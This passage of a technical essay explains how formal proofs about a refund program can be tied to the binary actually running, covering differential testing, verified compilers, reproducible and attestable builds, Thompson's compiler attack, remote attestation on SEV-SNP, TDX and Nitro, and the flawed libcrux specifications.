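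The result of random testing depends heavily on how the generator chooses inputs. Suppose the Rust version of the simple refund rule has a limit of 900 and the Lean version a limit of 500, so they differ only for unapproved amounts from 501 to 900. A generator that chooses amounts evenly from all 64-bit numbers and approvals by coin toss produces such a case about once in 10^17 runs, so 100,000 runs will almost certainly miss the difference. If it chooses amounts from 0 to 1,000 instead, about one run in five produces such a case. A fraudster doesn't choose amounts at random, so neither figure is the probability that someone will find and exploit the flaw.

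A test record should therefore contain the digests of the model, the production binary and the generator, along with the number of runs and the random seed, so that others can repeat the tests. Differential testing runs compiled code, so it also tests the compiler's work on the inputs it tries, provided that the company ships the same binary it tested. Fuzzing tools, which generate such inputs, often turn on extra checks, including the overflow check that Rust's release builds leave off. The flaw in the rule with a fee would then cause a crash in testing but a paid refund in service.

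Testing also helps before anyone attempts a proof. *SafeJIT* (2026) verifies a just-in-time compiler, which generates machine code while a program runs. Its model is a runnable Lean function, and comparing it with the C code on every compilation in the test suite exposed most of the model's mistakes within seconds. CyberScoop reports that Apple's engineers combined the methods in their cryptographic code, using proofs for the core mathematics and conventional tests where their verification tools could not reach.

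### Compilers with a correctness theorem

A verified compiler addresses the source-to-binary gap with a theorem about every program it can compile. CompCert, which Leroy described in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), translates C into assembly code, the readable form of machine code. Its proof is in Rocq, another proof assistant. The theorem has this form:

```
If   CompCert turns the C program S into the assembly program A
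and  S has no undefined behaviour,
then every observable behaviour of A is a behaviour that S allows.
```

Observable behaviour covers the program's exchanges with the outside world and whether it ends. Undefined behaviour is any operation that the C language gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. If the company proves that its C program never orders an unapproved refund above 500 and contains no undefined behaviour, the theorem implies that the assembly code never orders such a refund either.

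This combination works only if both proofs use the same formal definition of C, which is not guaranteed when they come from different proof assistants. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports a port of CompCert from Rocq to Lean, about 149,000 lines, in six weeks with parallel coding agents. With both proofs in Lean, a single kernel could check the theorems about the program and the compiler, and engineers could join them formally. The company would still need a proof about C code, so CompCert would not help with its Rust service.

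The theorem also covers compilation only as far as assembly code, which a separate assembler and linker turn into the binary. It describes the compiler as a mathematical function, but engineers run an executable that an OCaml compiler produced from that function.

Solidus, another verified compiler, has a single correctness theorem for the whole translation. That suits an attestation record, because the issuer can put the digest of one statement in the specification field and a reader has one statement to judge.

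A compiler theorem covers all programs, so it does not identify any particular binary. The bank has a file with digest b and still needs evidence that this compiler produced that file from the source with digest d. A SLSA provenance record can contain this claim, but the bank must trust whoever signed it.

### Validating one binary at a time

Instead of proving that a compiler is always right, engineers can check what it did on one occasion. Sewell, Myreen and Klein did this in 2013 for seL4, a small operating-system kernel whose C code has a correctness proof in Isabelle. Their method compares the C code with the finished binary, function by function:

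1. It converts the formal meaning of each C function into a graph of simple steps.
2. It converts the machine code of the same function into a graph of the same kind, with the help of a formal model of the Arm instruction set.
3. Automatic solvers look for a proof that the machine code does only what the C code allows.

An unmodified gcc produced the binary. The method succeeded at gcc's first optimisation level and for most of the kernel at the second. Heavier optimisation rearranges the code more, which makes the two graphs harder to match.

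Suppose a compiler mistakenly treats refund amounts as signed numbers. The binary would then treat an amount of 2^63 as negative, and therefore below 500, and allow the refund. Validation would fail because the two graphs disagree for that amount. Nobody has to trust the compiler, but the recipient must trust the solvers, the instruction model and the program that builds the graphs. The engineers must also repeat the whole check for every new binary, because a different compiler version or setting produces different machine code.

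The result fits well in a hash-bound record whose subject is one binary and whose predicate gives the digest of the source that binary matches. The link between source and binary depends on the binary's behavior, so it holds no matter who compiled it.

### Proofs about the machine code itself

Engineers can also skip the source and prove the theorem about the binary. On a 64-bit Arm processor (the architecture is called AArch64), the original refund rule, without the fee, needs four instructions:

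```
cmp   x0, #500        compare the amount with 500
cset  w8, ls          w8 = 1 if it was lower or the same, otherwise 0
orr   w0, w8, w1      combine with the approval by "or"
ret                   return w0 as the answer
```

The processor reads each instruction as a 32-bit number. The comparison with 500 is `F107D01F` in hexadecimal, and a comparison with 900 would be `F10E101F`. A proof about machine code starts from these numbers and a model of the processor, which gives each instruction's effect on registers and memory. The theorem is that whenever `x0` holds more than 500 and `w1` holds 0, the program returns with 0 in `w0`. Changing 500 to 900 in the program would change the text of the theorem, because the theorem includes the instruction's number.

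Google DeepMind applied this method to a widely used program in November 2026. Its AlphaProof Code is a system of AI agents that write and check Lean proofs. The target was libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, the work went through these stages:

1. The team defined the scope and wrote instructions for agents in different roles, such as specification writers and proof workers.
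2. Agents wrote Lean definitions of AArch64 instructions, registers, memory, system calls and Linux processes.
3. People and agents drafted the specifications of Signal's cryptography. The mathematical reasoning about the protocol came to just over 1.2 million lines of Lean.
4. Agents wrote another 5.3 million lines to show that the instructions in the binary satisfy the specifications.
5. Agents audited the result and flagged 1% of the codebase for people to review.

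The whole process took four weeks. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) reports, based on DeepMind's announcement, that human experts reviewed every specification. The theorems concern message secrecy, the parties' identities, and protection before and after an attacker temporarily gains control of a device.

The kernel checks most of the 6.5 million lines, so a reader doesn't have to. According to Libnanews' *Signal*, about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description (0.4% of the total) have to be right for the result to mean anything. The proof also doesn't cover the low-level cryptographic components. The theorems assume that each one meets a contract, so a mistake in one could break the guarantee.

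DeepMind's researchers tested the specifications by putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence that the specifications exclude those bugs, but weaker evidence that they exclude mistakes nobody has thought of yet. The researchers concluded that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and they spent most of their effort on specifications.

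DeepMind verified a build for Linux on Arm processors with some scaffolding around it, so ETV Bharat's description of the proofs as reaching "the exact code running on devices" is too strong for most users. An iPhone can't run a Linux binary, so its copy of libsignal is a different file with a different digest. An Android phone has a Linux kernel, but the result applies directly only if the library in the app contains the same machine code. For any other build, someone has to repeat the binary part of the proof, but the 1.2 million lines about the protocol can stay the same.

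The Beneficial AI Foundation's Signal Shot programme plans a machine-checked proof of the same messaging software in Lean, and Klaus and colleagues want to contribute their translation from Rust. A source-level proof would cover every platform for which Signal compiles that source, but the compiler would still have to be trusted for each one.

The machine description needs as much scrutiny as the specifications. In the SafeJIT project, the agent that wrote the proofs also wrote the model of the running process, and both bugs found later were in that model. *SafeJIT* concludes that a model chosen by the proof's author is a weak point, whether the author is a person or an agent, and recommends adversarial review.

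Comparing the model with a real processor also helps. *LNSym*, a Lean simulator for Arm machine code, includes conformance tests that do this. The build skips them on non-Arm machines, so a successful build there gives no evidence that the model matches a processor. A record based on such a model should state whether the tests ran and on what hardware.

A proof at this level is long. SafeJIT's proof is about 75 times the size of the code, although much of it is repetitive and the project took 29 days. The proofs of seL4's C code took experts about 20 person-years, before AI agents could do such work. The effort of writing proofs may soon matter less than the shortage of people able to judge a specification and an instruction model.

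### Builds that connect digests without a proof

Most companies will use an ordinary compiler and prove nothing about its output, but they can produce evidence that a given binary came from a given source.

A reproducible build gives the same bytes whenever someone builds the same source in the same way. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons. The compiler may insert the time or the name of the build folder, or the linker may take files in whatever order the disk returns them. Engineers have to remove these differences and use fixed versions of all tools. The bank can then compile the source itself and compare digests. If the company's binary contains a function that isn't in the source, the digests will differ.

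Several parties can rebuild the program independently, and one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a substituted binary. Besides the engineering work, the method requires a complete build by each rebuilder. Every rebuilder also needs the source code, so the method does not suit a company that wants to keep its program secret.

An attestable build, an idea Hugenroth and colleagues proposed in 2025, replaces the rebuilders with trusted hardware. A build program starts inside a TEE, and the hardware measures it. The program fetches a specific snapshot of the source, hashes it, and runs the company's build scripts in a sandbox to keep them from interfering with the record. It then hashes the finished binary, and the hardware signs a report that ties the two digests to the measurement of the build program. The recipient checks a signature and a few digests, which takes almost no time.

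The prototype added 42 seconds at the start of each build and made the build itself 14% longer, so a ten-minute build would take about twelve minutes. It compiled large projects, including the C compiler Clang, without changes to their source or build scripts, whereas making such projects reproducible can take a lot of work. Kettle works on the same principle.

The bank has to trust the hardware maker and the people who wrote the build program, rather than the operator of the build service as with ordinary SLSA provenance. The company can keep the source private if it is willing to reveal the source's digest.

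Neither kind of build checks what the program does. If a compiler bug turns the refund comparison into a signed one, every rebuilder will get the same faulty binary, and the TEE will sign it. A matching digest then shows that the flaw came from the recorded tools and not from tampering.

### Thompson's compromised compiler

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described an attack in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that leaves no trace in any source code. It uses the fact that people usually compile a compiler with an earlier version of itself. The attacker proceeds as follows:

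1. He adds code to the compiler's source that recognises the login program and inserts a secret password into it.
2. He adds more code that recognises the compiler's own source and inserts both additions into the new compiler.
3. He compiles this source and installs the resulting binary.
4. He deletes both additions from the source.

From then on, the clean source compiles into a compromised compiler, which compromises the next one. Such a compiler could recognise the refund function and compile it to allow any amount ending in 77777. The Lean proof would remain correct, and a reviewer who read every line of source, including the compiler's, would find no sign of the change.

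Reproducible builds don't help if all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, because they will all get the same compromised binary. An attestable build will sign that binary too. Recording the compiler's digest helps only after someone has discovered the attack and wants to find the affected programs. A verified compiler's theorem still holds, but its executable came from another compiler, which might be the compromised one. Differential testing would find the added behaviour only if a test used an amount ending in 77777.

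Validating the binary and proving properties of the machine code both detect the attack, because they examine the compiler's output and the extra instructions would break the proof. The attacker would then also have to compromise the proof checker, which is itself a compiled program. Doing so undetected is harder when the recipient can check the proof with several kernels written in different languages and built with different compilers.

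David A. Wheeler devised a test for the compiler itself, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose people normally build the suspect compiler, A, by compiling its source with A itself. The tester compiles A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, A1, differs from A in its bytes because T generates different code, but it should behave as the source specifies if T has not been tampered with. The tester then compiles A's source again with A1. The output should match A byte for byte, and any difference needs an explanation. The test requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input, and it cannot detect an attack that T also contains. Wheeler applied it to several compilers, including gcc.

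Since 2023, the Linux distribution GNU Guix has built its compilers in stages, starting from a 357-byte program that a person can inspect by hand. The computer that runs the build still needs an operating system that somebody compiled earlier.

### What a matching digest means for each link

Each row of this table assumes that the recipient has hashed a file and found the digest in a valid record of the kind named on the left. The last column also assumes that the source is clean and that an attacker has compromised the company's compiler in the way Thompson described.

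| Link | File with the matching digest | What the match then means | Effect of a compromised compiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation to Lean (Aeneas, Hax) | Source file | The theorem holds for this source, if the translator is faithful and callers meet the preconditions | Undetected, because the proof ends at the source |
| Differential testing (Cedar, btc-verified) | Tested binary | This program agreed with the proved model on the inputs that someone tried | Detected only if a test triggers it |
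| Verified compiler (CompCert, Solidus) | Binary | The program behaves as its source allows, if the verified compiler really produced it | Undetected if the attack is in the compiler that built the verified one |
| Validation of one binary (seL4) | Binary | This machine code does only what the source allows, if the solvers and the instruction model are right | Detected |
| Proof about machine code (AlphaProof Code) | Binary | The theorem holds for these bytes, if the instruction model and the assumed contracts are right | Detected |
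| Reproducible build | Binary | Independent builders got these bytes from this source with the recorded tools | Undetected if the builders share the compiler |
| Attestable build (Hugenroth and colleagues, Kettle) | Binary | A known build program got these bytes from this source inside trusted hardware | Undetected |

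## How can an outsider tell that the proved program is the one running?

The bank can now trace the refund theorem to a source folder and the source folder to a binary. It still cannot tell which program the company's server is running, since an operator could have started last month's binary. If the bank relied on the server's program to report its own digest, a modified program could send the digest of the proved one. In remote attestation, hardware computes the digest before the program starts and signs it with a key the program cannot access.

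### Who does what in remote attestation

The usual vocabulary comes from Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, which the IETF published as RFC 9334. Five of its roles matter for the refund service:

- The attester is the company's server. It produces evidence, a signed set of facts about its own state.
- The verifier appraises the evidence. The bank can do this itself or hire a specialist.
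- The relying party is the bank's payments department, which decides whether to carry out the server's refund orders.
- The endorser is the chip maker. Its certificate vouches that a certain signing key exists only inside a genuine chip.
- The reference value provider tells the verifier which measurements to expect. This is usually the software's maker, here the company.

If the bank hires a verifier, the result can reach the bank in two ways. In the passport model, the server sends its evidence to the verifier, gets a signed result back and shows it to any number of banks, so the result may be hours old when a bank sees it. In the background-check model, the server sends its evidence to each bank, which forwards it to the verifier, so the verifier must be available for each request. In both models, the bank only has to recognise the verifier's signature, not those of every chip maker.

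The bank should worry that the company is the reference value provider. The company states which measurement to expect and also runs the server, so a match shows only that the server's measurement agrees with the one the company stated. With public source and a reproducible build, the bank can compute the expected measurement itself. If the program is secret, the bank needs the build and audit certificates.

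A program cannot credibly measure itself, so Birkholz and colleagues separate the environment that measures from the one it measures. On an ordinary computer, code in read-only memory hashes the boot loader before starting it, and the boot loader then hashes the operating-system kernel. Nothing measures the code in read-only memory, so the bank has to rely on the endorser for that part.

### What the hardware measures at launch

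Cloud companies run their customers' programs in virtual machines, simulated computers that can share a physical server. The hypervisor, the cloud company's program that manages them, can normally read and change anything inside them. AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX encrypt a virtual machine's memory so that the hypervisor can't read it, and compute a hash of its initial contents.

On SEV-SNP, a separate security processor on the chip builds the measurement as the hypervisor loads the machine one page of memory at a time:

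```
new digest = SHA-384( old digest, digest of the page's contents,
                      address, page type, access permissions )
```

Each step includes the previous digest, so the same pages in a different order or at different addresses give a different result. The four main platforms measure different things:

| Platform | What it isolates | Launch measurement | What the measurement covers |
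|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | An enclave, a protected part of one program | MRENCLAVE | The enclave's code and data, with the position and protection of each page |
| Intel TDX | A virtual machine | MRTD | Initial memory, typically just the virtual firmware |
| AMD SEV-SNP | A virtual machine | MEASUREMENT | Firmware and initial processor state and, if the firmware starts the kernel directly, the kernel, its command line and its initial file system |
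| AWS Nitro Enclaves | A small virtual machine split off from a rented server | PCR0, PCR1 and PCR2 | The whole image, the kernel with its start-up files, and the application |

A correct measurement may therefore cover less than the bank expects. According to enclaive's *Attestation Report*, the hypervisor on TDX closes the MRTD register after loading the first pages, which typically hold the firmware. A bank that checked only MRTD would learn nothing about the kernel or the refund program. TDX has four more registers, which software in the virtual machine can extend at runtime. It also has three fixed fields for identifying the owner and configuration, according to the Linux kernel documentation (2025).

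Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses the name PCR0 for two different things. For a Nitro Enclave, PCR0 is the digest of the image, according to AWS's *Cryptographic attestation*. For an ordinary rented server with a virtual security chip, *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents* explains that PCR0 and PCR1 always hold constant values, so that AWS can update the early boot code safely. A bank that applied its enclave rule to ordinary servers would be checking a value that stays the same whichever program is running.

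Debug modes can also mislead a verifier. An enclave in debug mode reports registers full of zeros. If an engineer copied reference values from a debug-mode test run, the bank would accept every enclave in debug mode, whatever program it contained. SEV-SNP reports have a separate debug flag. Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, a primer from the company Confidential.ai, advise verifiers to require that it be off in production.

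### What Linux adds after launch

A Linux server loads programs, libraries and kernel modules after launch, and Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) keeps a list of their hashes.

The Linux kernel documentation (2008) describes the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA) as covering executables and other sensitive system files. When the system opens a file that the IMA policy covers, the kernel hashes the file and adds its path and digest to a log.

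An intruder who controls the kernel could edit that log, so the kernel also feeds each entry into a register outside its control. Software can extend the register but cannot set it to a chosen value:

```
new value = hash( old value, new log entry )
```

On a physical server, the register sits in a security chip, the TPM, and is usually PCR 10, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*. In an SEV-SNP virtual machine, it can sit in a virtual TPM at a privilege level that the operating system cannot reach. The verifier receives the log and a signed copy of the register, recomputes the register's value from the log and compares the two. If the log had entries A, B and C, and an intruder deleted B to hide a program he ran, the verifier would compute hash(hash(0, A), C), which would not match the register's value of hash(hash(hash(0, A), B), C).

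The verifier then checks each path and digest against its own rules. Imamura notes that rules rejecting particular digests are useful for excluding library versions with known security holes.

The log covers only the files that the policy selects for measurement. Under the built-in `exec_tcb` policy, the kernel measures files that the system executes or maps into memory as code, including kernel modules, according to openEuler's *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*. If the refund rule were a Python script and an ordinary user passed it to the Python interpreter, the log would list the interpreter but not the script. The company would need to add a policy rule to cover the script.

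### The full check of the refund program

Imamura's protocol links the measurement of a running machine to the build and audit certificates. Suppose the company compiles the Lean refund function directly and puts the resulting program in the initial file system of an SEV-SNP virtual machine, so the launch measurement covers it. One source folder holds the refund files and specifies the exact versions of the firmware and kernel.

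Before deployment, the company runs the folder through the attestable builder and the attestable auditor, then sends the bank both certificates. With invented digests, the bank ends up with this:

```
Running server:     measurement e83b...
Build certificate:  source 4c19...  build settings a70e...  measurement e83b...
Audit certificate:  source 4c19...  build settings a70e...  proof 6f52...
                    theorem and permitted axioms            verdict "accepted"
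```

The bank makes four checks:

1. It sends the server a nonce, a random number it has just generated. The server returns a report that contains the nonce and its measurement, and the bank verifies the signature with AMD's certificates.
2. It checks the build certificate in the same way as an audit certificate, by the report's signature, the digest of the certificate's values and the measurement of the public build program.
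3. It checks the audit certificate and compares the theorem and axioms with the ones it prescribed.
4. It requires that both certificates contain the same source digest and the same build settings, and that the measurement in the build certificate equals the server's.

If all four succeed, the checker accepted the bank's theorem for a source folder, the builder made an image from that folder, and the server started from that image. The bank has seen neither the source nor the image. The builder, like the auditor, has to be open to inspection. Since the bank only compares digests, the certificates can come from different hardware than the server's. For example, the audit could run on Intel's SGX.

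Now suppose the company runs a doctored program with a limit of 900. Its source digest is 91d7 and its measurement is 2ab6. The company gets an honest build certificate for it and sends this with the old audit certificate for the proved source. Every signature is valid, and every digest matches its own report. The fourth check fails, because one certificate contains source 91d7 and the other 4c19. Other combinations fail elsewhere:

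| What the company runs | Build certificate | Audit certificate | Why the bank refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored program | For the doctored source | For the proved source | The source digests differ |
| Doctored program | For the proved source | For the proved source | The server's measurement is 2ab6, but the certificate has e83b |
| Doctored program | For the doctored source | For the doctored source | The verdict is "rejected" |
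| Proved source, other build settings | For the other settings | For the original settings | The settings' digests differ |

A match in the last row shows only that the builder and the auditor received the same settings. A proof checker ignores compiler flags, so it would accept the theorem about the Rust rule with a fee whether overflow checks were on or off. An audit of that program would also have to inspect the overflow setting.

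### Fresh evidence from the right machine

The nonce prevents replay. Without it, the company could run the proved program on Monday, save the signed report, install the doctored program on Tuesday and keep sending Monday's report. Since nobody can predict the nonce, a report that contains it must be newer than the bank's request.

Birkholz and colleagues describe two alternatives to using a separate nonce for each request. The server can include a signed timestamp, but that requires a trustworthy clock, which many TEEs lack. Alternatively, a central service can regularly send out a new identifier, which every server includes in its evidence. With this second method, a bank with thousands of servers doesn't have to store a nonce for each request, but it has to tolerate identifiers that arrive late.

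A nonce shows that a report was signed after the nonce was sent, but the measurement in the report may be older. If a server started in March and answers a nonce in October, it sends the measurement from March. A bank that sent the nonce learns only that a machine launched with the measured bytes can still obtain a report.

The bank can't tell from the report whether it came from the machine handling refunds. The company could run the proved program on one server and a doctored one on another. When the bank sends a nonce to the doctored server, that server could forward it to the proved one and pass the genuine report back. To prevent this, the proved program generates the key for its encrypted connection with the bank, hashes the public key together with the nonce, and asks the hardware to include the hash in the report. SEV-SNP leaves 64 bytes for such data. The bank accepts refund orders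 only over a connection that uses this key.

This arrangement relies on the program never revealing its private key. The refund theorem doesn't cover the code that handles the key, so the link between the report and the connection depends on an unproved part of the program.

The build and audit certificates need no nonce because they record the results of finished computations. If source 4c19 produced measurement e83b in June, that is still true in October, and the certificate is meant to be reused for every later check. The statement "this server runs e83b", however, can become false at any moment.

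### What a matching measurement leaves out

In SEV-SNP's usual launch, the measurement omits file systems that the machine mounts later and code that it downloads. The company can cover a disk by putting the disk's digest in the kernel command line, which the hardware measures. The kernel then checks each block as it reads it and rejects any that has changed.

Shared libraries need the same care because, as Imamura points out, a library installed on the server can change while the application's own file stays the same. If the refund program took its comparison of large numbers from such a library, a modified copy could report that 600 is at most 500. A reproducible build wouldn't reveal this, since the modified library is not part of the build. IMA would log the modified library, but the bank would see the entry only if it asked for the log.

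A configuration change can defeat the theorem's purpose without any change to the code. The function may receive `approved` from a service whose address is in a settings file. If an operator changes that address to a service that always answers "yes", the program pays a refund of 600, and the theorem about unapproved refunds remains true. To guard against this, the platforms provide fields where the host can put the digest of a settings file when a virtual machine starts. Software inside the machine hashes the file it receives and stops if the digests differ, and the bank compares the field with the value it expects. The Confidential Containers project uses this method to fix which container images a machine may run.

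An attacker can also change a program after the hardware has measured it. For example, a crafted message could exploit a memory error in the code that parses incoming messages and overwrite the approval value. The launch measurement would stay the same, and so would the IMA log, because the system loaded no new file. Asad and colleagues add that an attacker who takes over the program before it requests a report could make it vouch for the attacker's own connection key.

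Some time always passes between the evidence and the action that depends on it. Birkholz and colleagues write that the verifier can only shorten this gap to a length it finds acceptable. If the bank asks for a new report every ten minutes, an attack could go unnoticed for nearly ten minutes, and an attack in memory for much longer. Replacing the whole program is harder to hide because the connection key disappears with the old program's memory, unless the program stored the key elsewhere.

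### Revocation, updates and rollback

When a chip maker revokes a vulnerable platform version, the company has to repeat both the audit and the build. If the build is reproducible, the new image has the same measurement as the one on the server, and the server can keep running while the company replaces the certificate. Otherwise, the measurements differ, the fourth check fails, and the company has to deploy the new image.

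AMD derives each chip's signing key from secrets in the silicon and from the firmware version, so the bank can recognise a report signed under old firmware. The bank sets the oldest version it accepts. It also has to fetch AMD's list of revoked certificates, which a careless verifier might skip because the signature check works without it.

A security patch for the Linux kernel also changes the refund server's measurement, even though `allowed` stays the same. The bank doesn't need a new reference value, because it accepts any measurement with two matching certificates. The company has to run the builder and the auditor again, which is quick for a proof that takes seconds to check.

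Some verifiers avoid this work by checking who signed the image instead of checking its measurement. Nitro's PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the enclave's image, and AWS recommends a rule based on PCR8 and the server's access role because the rule stays valid when the image changes. SGX and SEV-SNP offer similar fields. A signer-based rule protects the company against a cloud operator who tries to start a different image, but it doesn't protect the bank against the company, which could sign the doctored program with the same key.

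A rollback returns a system to an older version that was once acceptable, such as the refund image from before the limit was cut to 200. The old version's certificates are genuine and still match. The bank can stop this by requiring a new theorem with the limit of 200, since the old audit certificate contains the old theorem. But if the update fixed a memory error in the message parser, the theorem is the same for both versions, and the bank has to reject the old measurement explicitly.

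Version numbers are of limited help to an outsider. SGX and SEV-SNP reports can include a security version number for the software, but the company that owns the software assigns it and could give its old image a higher number. The number is useful to the company when it suspects the cloud operator of restarting old images.

### Programs on a public blockchain

Checking the running program takes much less machinery on a public blockchain, because anyone can read it. Suppose the company turns the refund rule into a smart contract, a program stored at a fixed address on the Ethereum blockchain. Every full node holds the contract's bytecode and repeats its calculations. The bank can run a node, copy the bytecode and hash it, without relying on a chip maker or a signed report. Ethereum uses a hash function called Keccak-256, so if the record contains a SHA-256 digest, the bank has to hash the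 bytes again with SHA-256.

Another contract can read the digest with one instruction, `EXTCODEHASH`, check it, and order the refund in the same transaction. Ethereum runs each transaction without interruption by others, so this closes the gap between check and use that remains on a server.

If a contract is an upgradeable proxy, an outsider cannot tell from its digest which rules it runs. Developers cannot normally edit a deployed contract, so many of them publish a small proxy contract that customers use and a separate logic contract that holds the rules. The proxy reads the logic contract's address from its own storage and runs the code there. Whoever holds the administrator's key can change that address. If the company points the proxy to a logic contract with a limit of 500 on Monday and to one with a limit of 900 on Tuesday, the proxy's bytecode and digest stay the same, so a proof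 record with the proxy as its subject would still match on Tuesday.

The record's subject should therefore be the logic contract. The bank has to read the stored address, hash the code there and find out who can change the address. It has to repeat the check for each block of transactions, or insist on a time lock, which delays every upgrade by a few days. Even without a proxy, a contract may keep the limit in storage and provide a function to change it, in which case the digest covers the code that checks the limit but not the limit's value.

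### When the signing key leaks

A server's attestation is trustworthy only if its chip's signing key stays secret. In 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation keys from current platforms by intercepting the traffic between processor and memory. It requires physical access to the machine and, according to Imamura, equipment costing under a thousand dollars. With an extracted key, the company could sign a report with measurement e83b and the bank's latest nonce while running the doctored program on an ordinary computer. It could also forge the build and audit certificates.

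Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind fall outside what their products are designed to resist. Asad and colleagues agree, writing that such results "confirm rather than refute" that classification. The exclusion is acceptable for a customer who rents a machine in a guarded data centre and worries about the hypervisor. It is a problem for the bank if the refund server is in the company's own building, because the company then has both physical access and a motive to tamper. AMD has added a start-up check against BadRAM, a related attack in which a memory module makes two addresses refer to the same memory location, and SEV-SNP reports show whether the check finished.

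Software flaws have also exposed keys. Asad and colleagues cite researchers who chained several firmware flaws to extract the secret from which the signing key is derived on first-generation SEV-SNP chips. AMD has patched the entry point, but an attacker with a leaked secret can forge reports for any firmware version on that chip, so requiring a minimum version does not prevent the forgery.

The bank can reduce these risks by accepting only particular chips, such as those in a cloud provider's data centres. Birkholz and colleagues describe this as a common reason to trust individual devices rather than every device the manufacturer has made. SEV-SNP reports contain a chip identifier, but some cloud providers use an alternative key that hides it.

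### Proofs about attestation itself

Earlier proofs about attestation covered single parts, such as the cryptography in the firmware. A proof of the whole exchange must cover three kinds of code: the client's, the enclave's and whatever unknown code carries messages between them. *Cerisier* (Rousseau, Carnier and colleagues, 2026) presents the first program logic, a set of rules for proving facts about programs, that covers all three. The logic's soundness proof is checked in Rocq.

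Their model is a capability machine, a processor on which a program can use memory only through tokens that it cannot forge. In one example, a client asks an enclave for a result that should be 42, and an adversary passes the messages between them. The proof goes like this:

1. The prover chooses a property for every message the enclave attests, here that the result is 42.
2. The prover shows that the enclave's code, which the client can identify by its digest, attests only such messages.
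3. A general theorem covers the adversary, whatever its code. The adversary cannot produce a message that passes as the enclave's unless the message has the chosen property.
4. The prover shows that the client, after checking the enclave's identity and the message, always ends up with 42.

For refunds, the property would be that the enclave attests an order only if `allowed` returned "yes" for it. The theorem about the function would then cover the orders the bank receives, even if the company wrote everything between the function and the bank.

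Rousseau and colleagues also prove an example in which two enclaves check each other, and a second with a trusted sensor. But their machine is a simplified research design, not a chip the bank would encounter. It handles attestation between programs on one computer, where the processor authenticates them with tokens instead of signatures sent over a network. They believe the reasoning carries over to other trusted hardware. Nobody has yet shown this for SGX, TDX or SEV-SNP, whose firmware and hardware are far larger than the model.

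VRASED, published in 2019, is closer to a real device. It provides remote attestation for small microcontrollers, which have no TEE. A fixed routine computes a keyed hash of the device's memory and a fresh challenge from the verifier. A small added circuit monitors the processor and resets it if any other code reads the key or anything interrupts the routine. VRASED's developers verified the circuit with a model checker, which explores every state of a finite model, and reused a hashing routine that already had a proof.

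In 2022, Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens examined VRASED and another verified design for the same family of processors and found practical attacks on both. They traced the failures across the two designs to mistakes in the reasoning, differences between the models and the hardware, and attacker abilities that the models omitted.

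## How have formally verified systems failed with their proofs intact?

The attacks on VRASED changed neither the proved files nor the theorem, so a correct attestation record of the proofs would have stayed valid. Other verified systems have failed in the same way, and the recipient of a record needs to know which failures it could have revealed.

### Wrong formulas in the libcrux specification

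libcrux is a library of cryptographic code that the company Cryspen writes in Rust and advertises as formally verified. Its engineers translate the Rust with hax and write specifications and proofs in F*, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) documents three errors in the specifications and proofs for the key-agreement method ML-KEM.

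The first error concerns rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3328, and to save space the sender transmits only d bits of each. The recipient restores an approximate value by multiplying the d-bit number x by 3329, dividing by 2^d and rounding to the nearest whole number. Programs usually round a division by adding half the divisor first and then dropping the remainder. Half of 2^d is 2^(d−1), but the specification added 1664 at every setting:

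```
correct:         (3329·x + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d
specification:   (3329·x + 1664)    / 2^d
```

The figure 1664 is half of 3329, rounded down. It belongs in the opposite step, compression, where 3329 is the divisor.

| d | x | Result in the specification | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 832 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2496 | 1665 |
| 4 | 1 | 312 | 208 |
| 10 | 1 | 4 | 3 |

The two formulas disagree on every input when d is 1, 4, 5 or 10, as Symbolic Software states. It states the same for d = 11, but there the specification adds 640 too much before a division by 2,048, which changes the result for only 640 of the 2,048 possible inputs.

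The second error is in the specification of encryption. ML-KEM stores a polynomial either as a list of 256 coefficients or in a transformed form that makes multiplication fast. Adding a polynomial in one form to one in the other gives a meaningless result, and the specification did this because it omitted the conversion back to coefficients. Both errors date from the first version of the file, in August 2024. The Rust code that users run rounds correctly and includes the conversion, so neither error gave anybody a wrong key.

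The third error is a lemma that falsely states that every number a certain function reads from a byte string fits in one bit. The function reads 12-bit numbers, which go up to 4095. A developer had copied the line from the one-bit version of the function.

F* would have rejected the lemma if it had checked the proof. But the project's build settings put slow modules on a list that F* accepts without checking, and Symbolic Software found no script in the repository that turned the full check on. Cryspen's status page listed the module as fully verified, although a comment at the top of the file gave its status as "Lax".

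A full check would have caught the rounding error, because the code and the specification compute different values and no valid proof could show that they agree. Symbolic Software also argues that complete proofs would only have shown that the code was correct against the wrong definition, but that argument applies to cases where the code and the specification share a mistake, for example because one person misread the standard and wrote both.

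An attestation record stating that the project built without errors would have verified, but a laboratory that examined the build configuration and refused unproved assumptions could not have issued a record for these modules.

Symbolic Software quotes a reply dated 12 February 2026 in which Cryspen, addressing earlier findings, wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" so far and attributed two known defects to code outside the verified part. The three later errors don't entirely refute this, since they lie in specifications and proofs and the running code was correct, but they show that the checked part was smaller than stated on the status page. The two companies were in open dispute by then, and Symbolic Software sells audits, so its harsher judgements deserve some caution. Its technical claims come with file names, line numbers and commits that anyone can look up.

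### True theorems that promise too little

A theorem can also be correct, fully checked and worthless. Suppose that the company's web form accepts amounts from 1 to 500, and an engineer records this as a definition and adds it to the refund theorem:

```
def Valid (amount : Nat) : Prop :=
  1 ≤ amount ∧ amount ≤ 500

theorem no_large_unapproved_refund
    (amount : Nat) (v : Valid amount) (h : amount > 500) :
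    allowed amount false = false := by
  exfalso
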